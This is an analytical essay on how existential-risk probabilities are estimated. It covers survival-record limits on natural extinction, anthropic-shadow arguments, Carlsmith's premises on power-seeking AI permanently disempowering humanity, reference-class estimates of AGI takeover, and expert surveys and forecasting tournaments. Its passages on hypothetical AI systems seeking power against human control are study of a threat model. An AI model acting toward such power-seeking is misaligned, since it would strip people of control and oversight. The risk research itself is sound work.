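Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their result against the lifespans of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If those lifespans follow the same exponential curve, the medians imply an extinction risk of between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 14,000 per century.

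The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 5,600 chance of extinction per century for each species. Another estimate from fossils is less than a quarter of that. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a similar background rate for vertebrates, 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century.

These figures support Ord's total better than human survival does, but they depend on treating humans as typical hominins or mammals. Many species disappeared gradually, through competition or by evolving into other species, and our ancestors probably drove some other hominins to extinction. If only sudden global disasters can threaten a species as widespread as ours, mass extinctions are a better reference class. There have been five major ones in 541 million years, or about one per million centuries. Including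 13 smaller ones raises the rate to about one per 300,000 centuries. The estimates vary by a factor of 200 depending on the reference class, but all are well below the firm limit.

The survival record also provides evidence about how likely a supereruption is to kill everyone, which counts of eruptions don't show. At one supereruption every 17,000 years, humans would have lived through about 12 on average. The chance of surviving them all would be 84% if each had a 1.5% chance of causing extinction, and 17% if each had a 15% chance. The full record therefore favours the lower figure by about five to one, whereas Toba and Taupō alone hardly distinguished between them. With a return period of 700,000 years, though, there might have been no eruptions to survive, and the record would provide almost no evidence about how deadly they are.

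### Only survivors can look back

Anyone who studies the human past will find that humans survived, whether the true extinction rate is high or low, because extinction would have left nobody to study it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when people can observe only the cases in which they exist. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect makes natural catastrophes look rarer than they are. The title refers to disasters that observers can't find in their own past because nobody would be there to find them.

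In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some period with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. They set P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. On 500 of them nothing happens, and 50 of the other 500 come through the catastrophe, which leaves 550 planets with people on them. Only 50 of those 550, or 1 in 11, have a catastrophe in their past, although the true chance was 1 in 2. The general formula for the ratio between the two is

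(1 − P + PQ) / Q,

which is 5.5 here and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events which would certainly kill everyone, estimates from the historical record deserve no confidence at all.

They think some hazards are affected more than others. Astronomers count asteroids in space and supernovae in other galaxies, and those counts would be the same even if one had caused a disaster on Earth. But the record of supereruptions comes entirely from Earth, and Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the Toba eruption may have cut humanity to about 1,000 people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after the eruption, and that most great ape species show no population crash at that time. If humans had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, their relatives would probably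 show clearer signs of disaster.

### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply to the more general objection by modelling the time it takes a species to become capable of studying its own past. In the simplest version, this step has the same small chance of happening every year. If it takes a million years on average and extinction usually comes within a thousand, almost every species dies out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they have only a short history to study. A history of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. However slow the step is, the 10% limit in this model rises only to about 1 in 53,000 per year and the firm limit to 1 in 12,000.

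The reply fails if observers need a fixed amount of time to appear. If humans needed at least 195,000 years before they could begin to study their past, only the remaining 5,000 years count as evidence on this approach. The 10% limit would then be about 4.5% per century, which is practically useless.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a rigid schedule implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million, which does not change the argument). Anyone who accepts that humans were lucky enough to survive at those odds should also accept that they could have been lucky enough to develop science early. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

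However, people could make tools long before they could date fossils. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the end of the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago, seems to have helped make civilisation possible. If farming required a warm climate, then the climate partly determined when it began. But an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago would have given humans a chance to start sooner.

### Thomas's case against the shadow

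Thomas argues that no correction is needed. He grants that survivors tend to find few disasters in their past, but says that survival is evidence that disasters are rare, and that the two effects cancel.

In the toy model, suppose a planet's history covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11, and each eruption had a 90% chance of ending life. Because of the shadow, a record like this is about 15 times as likely among surviving planets if the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 as if it is 1 in 11. But a planet is about 79,000 times as likely to survive all 22 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Dividing the second number by the first gives odds of more than 5,000 to one in favour of 1 in 11, the observed frequency. Thomas compares the mistake of ignoring the chance of survival to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how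 common the disease is.

He also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no extinction risk. Her existence does not depend on what happens on Earth, so she can treat its record as ordinary evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about eruptions and survival. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

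The same criticism applies to the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who take it as given that humans became observers before dying out and then calculate how much evidence the 200,000 years add. Thomas also counts humans' having survived to become observers as evidence. The chance of everything observed is then exp(−mT) multiplied by the chance that observers appear within 200,000 years, given survival. The second factor does not depend on the extinction rate m, so it does not affect the comparison between rates. The original limits therefore still hold, even if observers need a fixed time to appear.

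Thomas acknowledges that one of his premises is controversial. Suppose Jack at first knows only that he is some person, not which one. He is then more likely to learn that he is Jack in a world with few people than in one with many, so learning it favours worlds where extinction comes early. Thomas answers that people should match their credences to known chances in ordinary situations, and should not let such a strange starting point overturn this. Philosophers who think that reasoning must start there can reject his conclusion. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he does not actively use such theories, but that some of them would create problems for his claims if true.

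Thomas's argument is persuasive because the shadow requires Jack and Jill to draw different conclusions about volcanoes from the same geological facts. Even without this argument, the survival limit holds within a factor of two in the simplest model, and the lifespans of other species provide separate evidence.

### Whether past rates still apply

The calculation covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. If the rate varied in the past, the same formula limits its average, which a recent increase would barely affect. Humans are probably harder to wipe out than they used to be. Ord notes in the interview that humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, and they now live on many continents with more kinds of crops and better technology. *Extinction of the human species* observes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone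 across all these environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Technology can also make a natural event more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a small asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack, and a disease that air travel spreads everywhere. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* reports a study's estimate that the yearly chance of a pandemic like the 1918 flu was between 0.3% and 1.9% over the period studied, and a projection that outbreaks of new diseases will become about three times as likely. Manheim's *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk* (2018) argues that the chance of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests.

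Past survival still puts some limit on such mixed risks. Natural disease could carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the firm limit allows. Lower estimates require no such increase. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 0.05% for extinction by natural pandemic before 2100, which is well within the limit.

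The record is too short to give a useful limit on dangers that humans have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and with T set to 81, the 10% limit is 94% per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, although they acknowledge that this relies far more on speculation. In one example, they take President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, between one in three and even, and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in extinction. The result is more than four times their firm limit on annual natural risk, but it depends on Kennedy's guess and an assumed extinction rate. For AI systems more powerful than any yet built, T is zero and the formula gives no limit.

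## AI risk estimates built from step-by-step arguments and reference classes

Analysts most often estimate AI risk by surveying experts and combining their answers. Two other methods also depend on judgement, but they show more of the reasoning, including where the judgement enters. Analysts can break the feared outcome into steps and assign a probability to each, or they can look for past cases similar enough to advanced AI to provide a rate.

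### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the best-known step-by-step estimate, assesses the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and worries that they would seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

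| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
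| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The chance that two premises are both true is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The same rule extends to six, so the credences can be multiplied even if the premises aren't independent. Someone who accepts all six credences must also accept the 5%.

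Carlsmith bases his credences on arguments. For the first, he draws on forecasts of AI progress by his colleagues and other experts. He has slight doubts about the premise on incentives because collections of specialised tools might do the same work without any planning system. He gives the premise about difficulty only 40% because developers just need a system to behave well in the situations it will meet, and tests may expose many faults before deployment. On the step from damage to total loss of power, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

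Carlsmith's 5% also covers less than Ord's 10%, because it stops at 2070 and leaves out misuse of AI by people. It is a lower bound even for the risk it does cover, since AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates existential outcomes that pass through a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Leaving out the second group means assuming that its probability is zero. Carlsmith's argument would miss at least some of that group because it requires a trillion dollars of damage.

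In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that put his estimate above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but small increases in the individual credences could produce it. If each of the first five rises by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, the product is 10.3%. Raising only the credence that APS systems will be possible by 2070, to 100%, gives 7.9%.

Larger changes to the credences move the total substantially. Lowering every credence by 15 percentage points gives 0.8%, while raising every one by 15 points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 18%, about 23 times as much. Someone who is generally too gloomy about AI might err in the same direction on all six premises. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises give a range from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. The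 odds for asteroid 2024 YR4 also changed a great deal, but because astronomers had measured its position again.

### Whether the number of premises drives the answer

Some critics distrust any estimate that multiplies many probabilities. People are reluctant to call a step 99% certain, so each extra step tends to lower the product. Ten steps at 90% each give about 35%, and twenty give about 12%. An author could therefore make almost any danger look small by splitting the argument for it into enough steps.

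When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives several stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so the later chances should have been higher. With 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the other five, the result would have been 16%.

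Carlsmith accepts that these biases are real, but replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. As a check, he restated his argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe, which again comes to about 5%. He also restated the premises positively, as reasons why humanity will be fine, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

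The agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith tried to keep his numbers consistent and says he had grown used to thinking in six steps. A better test would give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the longer one.

The way the steps are joined matters as much as how many there are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities but arranges them in two paths:

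p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. Disaster follows if the AI is badly aligned (p₃), or if it is well aligned but humans can't correct it (p₄). With all four at 50%, the two paths add up to about 19%, whereas a single chain requiring all four would give about 6%. Adding a premise therefore lowers the total if it is another condition for disaster, but raises it if it is another route to disaster. Carlsmith's six premises are all conditions, though he adds a percentage point or two at the end for other routes.

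### Looking for past cases

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) instead collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than people in all areas. The table gives his results for human extinction over fifty years. The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product, so very small values pull it down much further than they pull down an ordinary average. For 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%.

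| Reference class | Lowest to highest | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Harm from current AI systems | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

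The weighted averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Freitas-Groff's overall range is from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070. When he combines the classes, the ordinary average is 3.75%, more than 100 times the geometric mean of 0.03%.

Estimates can also differ widely within a single reference class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk for a species that meets a more intelligent one. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives a rate of 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. All three estimates use the same extinctions and differ only in which species count as "more intelligent".

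The estimate from earlier inventions has a different weakness, which is that no invention has ever caused human extinction. A rate of zero would be too confident, so Freitas-Groff starts with a prior (a probability distribution chosen before looking at the data) and updates it. After n harmless inventions, his prior gives the next one a chance of extinction of

0.5 / (n + 1).

Seven harmless inventions give an estimate of 6%, and 81 give 0.6%, close to the ends of Freitas-Groff's range. The estimate therefore depends on how many past inventions seemed threatening at the time, which he says is subjective. It also depends on the prior. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives 1/(n + 2) for n harmless inventions, which is nearly twice as high.

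Extrapolating from the harm done by today's AI systems is closer to the method used for natural hazards, but it also works poorly. Freitas-Groff calls his own extrapolation from recorded AI incidents tenuous. titotal illustrates the difficulty using terrorism, for which researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. Extending the trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion over the next fifty years, but the trend has held across only three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the estimate extends it across seven more. If the trend curved slightly downward, the probability would be at least 1,000 times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths to extrapolate from, and the systems involved were much weaker than the ones people fear.

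One reference class for AI risk is other alleged extinction threats, which include asteroid impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. An analyst who estimates AI risk from this class assumes that AI is about as dangerous as those hazards, so the estimate can't show how AI compares with them.

Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the exercise shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. In his collection, worry about AI depends heavily on taking seriously what humans did to other animals. He gives that class the most weight and the class of other extinction threats the next most. The reply is fair, but the weights are his own judgement and strongly affect the total.

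Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's present resources AGI might come to control. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%, and he thinks existential risk lies between these figures and the ones for extinction. Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's 5% are consistent with this, as are far lower figures.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

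P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The published estimate is P(X|A), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the overall estimate about 1,000 times the published one. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would most likely have been flawed.

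A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which estimates that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers don't need retracting, so the share with flaws must be higher. Flaws can be in the background theory, in the model that applies it, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory of a cooling Earth left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, and gave an age of 20 to 40 million years. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Ord's tenfold error about the Toba eruption was in the arithmetic.

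The main case in the paper is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. An influential analysis from 1999 put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

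Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case, which had relied partly on the Earth's survival and ignored the selection effect behind the anthropic shadow. Correcting for this gave an even lower upper limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year. Thomas disputes reasoning based on the anthropic shadow, so experts could still disagree about whether the original argument was wrong.

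Ord and colleagues then considered a larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for such a confident figure. They praised the physicists, though, for using several arguments to rule out dangerous black holes. One is that such black holes should evaporate. Another is that if they didn't, they would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. Adding a second argument that could fail only for different reasons reduces the risk that an unnoticed mistake undermines the safety case.

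### What this does to very small natural figures

The same formula can be applied to natural hazards. The next table uses the two 1 in 1,000 values from the example above and treats each figure as the result of a single argument.

| Figure for the next 100 years | As published | Allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Extinction-level impact (Salotti) | 1 in 300,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
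| Asteroid or comet (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption (Ord) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Unaligned AI (Ord) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The smallest figures change the most, and the first two become almost identical. Ord may already have allowed for such errors in his table, since he had published the formula twelve years earlier. But a reader who treats 1 in 300 million as a measured fact is trusting the calculation far more than is usually justified.

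Humanity's survival record limits this correction for natural hazards. Even if the astronomy behind the estimate for stellar explosions is wrong, the chance that one will cause extinction is still probably below about 1 in 1,000 per century. The survival record provides the kind of second argument that Ord and colleagues recommend, because it does not depend on counts of stars, craters or eruptions. Ord's estimate of 1 in a billion for stellar explosions may therefore be a thousand times too low, but the risk would still be far smaller than his figure for AI.

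The AI row hardly changes because the table gives the argument only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, which is implausibly low for a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet. If Carlsmith's original argument instead has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 0.1%, the overall estimate falls from 5% to 3.5%. If the true risk in that case is 20%, the estimate rises to 9.5%. A flaw in Carlsmith's argument could mean that the risk is higher or lower, whereas a flaw in an argument for a tiny risk almost always means that it is higher. There is also no record of survival to limit how far the AI estimate might move.

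### Rating the methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found that every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They also rated ten methods on how well each uses the evidence and handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are.

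| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
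| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by track record or peers | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. A Bayesian network is similar, but it gives each part probabilities that depend on the other parts, so it can handle causes that influence one another. Beard and colleagues do not choose a best method overall, but they recommend more structured expert discussion, particularly for AI, where analysts have mostly used simple surveys.

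Natural risk estimates based on counting past impacts or eruptions fall under extrapolation and toy models, a category that surprisingly scores slightly lower for rigour than one person's opinion. But the category is very broad. It also includes two estimates of the chance that flu research would start a pandemic, which differed by a factor of more than 10 million even though both used the same simple model of a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment. Published rates for supereruptions, by contrast, differ by a factor of fifty, and astronomers can check the crater record for large asteroids against telescope surveys. The ratings can reasonably guide the choice of method, but they are a poor guide to how far to trust a particular number.

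Seth Baum, a risk analyst, replied in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the easiest methods tend to give the poorest results, so quick estimates deserve suspicion. He also argued that a number is worth producing only if it could change a decision. For example, if an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whether the risk is 1% or 10%. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between ease and quality but maintained that researchers could easily improve on both.

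*The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) lists restricting AI among the harder decisions that may require numerical risk estimates, since restrictions could also deprive society of benefits, including protection from other catastrophes. Baum suggests using near misses where there are no disasters to count. His group has compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii, which officials corrected after 38 minutes. Someone must still judge how close each incident came to causing a war.

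### What the newest models use as data

Beard and colleagues note that researchers had applied fault trees to AI safety by 2020. Several papers since late 2025 extend such engineering methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines fault trees and Bayesian networks with "key risk indicators", measurements of a system's behaviour that serve as indirect evidence of danger.

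*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from AI-assisted crimes such as ransomware attacks. Its Bayesian network divides an attack into stages, and experts estimate the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before, much as Carlsmith did with his premises. The measured inputs are AI systems' scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. The model converts these scores into indicators and then into the probability of a successful attack and the expected losses per year. The scores measure performance on tests, and the step from a test score to a real crime depends on judgement. Ransomware attacks are common enough that researchers could later compare the predictions with actual losses.

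Estimates for rarer and worse outcomes rely more on judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly because they need no history of catastrophes, and it fills them with experts' plausible ranges instead of calibrated frequencies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise recommends expert judgement for alignment failures, which have no historical record, but warns that experts may overrate dangers recently in the news. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on catastrophic AI risk still tends to express uncertainty by describing scenarios, without modelling the probabilities explicitly.

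A step-by-step model can help show where people disagree, but it can't supply the missing frequencies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagree on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. It suggests estimating the chance that each of the most promising methods of control would work, which would at least tie part of the estimate to experiments.

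*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI systems to estimate this risk, using the exact wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Language models learn from text that includes many people's estimates of the risk, so their 10% is hardly independent of the human opinions it resembles.

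## AI risk estimates from expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and forecasting tournaments both ask people for estimates and usually report the median. Surveys collect quick answers from many researchers, while tournaments have fewer participants, who explain, debate and revise their estimates over several months. A 2022 tournament covered both AI and natural hazards under the same rules, so its results show how much the same people disagreed about each.

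### What AI researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point outperform humans at every task, so the 5% is not a risk per century. Comparing it with an impact rate would also require an estimate of when such machines will arrive.

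About 17% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied. Half of those put the risk at 5% or more, so the survey shows only that about 1 in 12 of the people contacted gave an estimate that high. People who worry about AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, although the 83% who did not reply may hold similar views. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that combining forecasts does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

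The wording of a question also affects the estimates. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of its question about extinction. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and its median was 5%. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants and a response rate of about 15%, produced the same two medians. Changing a few words doubled the median, though that difference is small compared with the other uncertainties about AI.

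### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions that are settled within about two years. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and others studied nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two totals, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters because 88 answered the AI question.

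The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private, then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning, read what others had written and revised their forecasts. Teammates voted on who had made the most useful comments, and the institute paid cash prizes to the winners.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasters who correctly predicted human extinction could not be paid for it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written by the researchers who went on to run the tournament, describes existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecasts were more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses who would have been right if humans are still alive then, the people who gave AI a 3%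 chance of killing everyone or those who gave it 0.4%. Survival has a 97% chance on the first view and a 99.6% chance on the second, so it would favour the second by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. The method assumes that careful thought brings people nearer to the truth, and that it is also the best way to predict other people's careful answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for AI risk, because there is little evidence to consider and because anyone entering a second tournament could start from the published medians of the first.

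Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, lower than the typical superforecaster's estimate, though that group had only five people. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts together, so their higher scores may reflect knowledge of their colleagues' views rather than skill at predicting the future.

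### The same forecasters on nature and on AI

The next table gives median forecasts of human extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000. The natural row covers hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes but not disease.

| Cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
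| AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasting closed in October 2022, so the three columns cover roughly 8, 28 and 78 years. The natural figures rise almost exactly in proportion to these periods, and each implies a risk of about 1 in 2 million per year. The superforecasters evidently thought of natural extinction as a state risk with a constant rate. Their AI figure rises 3,800-fold across the columns, and the AI experts' figure rises 150-fold, because both groups expected the danger to come from systems that did not yet exist.

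The comparison between AI and natural hazards depends heavily on the time period. The median superforecaster thought natural hazards were four times as likely as AI to wipe out humanity by 2030, but AI was nearly 90 times as likely as natural hazards to do so by 2100.

The superforecasters' estimate for natural hazards is equivalent to about 0.0055% per century, close to Ord's total of 0.01%. Ord's 10% for AI is 26 times their 0.38%, partly because his definition is broader and his period is twenty years longer. Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear to natural risk, but Ord puts AI risk at 100 times nuclear risk and the superforecasters put it at five times. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between all three risks and differ only on the absolute level is therefore only partly right.

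Experts and superforecasters seem to have agreed about the risk of human extinction from natural causes by 2100. The median across all forecasts was about 0.005%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.0043%. Experts supplied nearly half of the forecasts, so their median was probably similar. But the two groups' medians for extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight.

The medians don't show how much individual estimates differed. The next table pools all participants except the few who answered exactly zero. Its figures are totals for 78 years, converted from annual rates in the tournament's data.

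| Cause of extinction by 2100 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Ratio of 95th to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 66,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 | 5,600 |
| AI | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.7 | 390,000 |

Estimates varied most for AI. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some superforecasters answered zero. Even among the AI experts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more.

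Participants' estimates vary more for natural hazards than for nuclear weapons, despite the evidence from craters and eruption deposits. Humanity's survival so far puts a firm upper limit of 1 in 14,000 per year on the rate of natural extinction, or about 0.6% over 78 years. At least one participant in twenty gave natural extinction a 1% chance or more, and the highest answer was 50%. Unless nature has recently become far more dangerous, those forecasts are too high, whoever made them. No similar record exists for AI, so neither an estimate of 37% nor one of one in a million can be rejected in this way.

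A second check suggests that the superforecasters may have underestimated the risk of natural catastrophes. They gave a 0.05% chance that a natural hazard would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. If supereruptions happen once in 15,000 years, as RAND estimated, the chance of at least one in 78 years is about 0.5%. The superforecasters would have to believe either that nine in ten supereruptions kill fewer than 10% of people or that RAND's return period is much too short. Either view is defensible, and the disagreement is specific enough for volcanologists and climate scientists to investigate.

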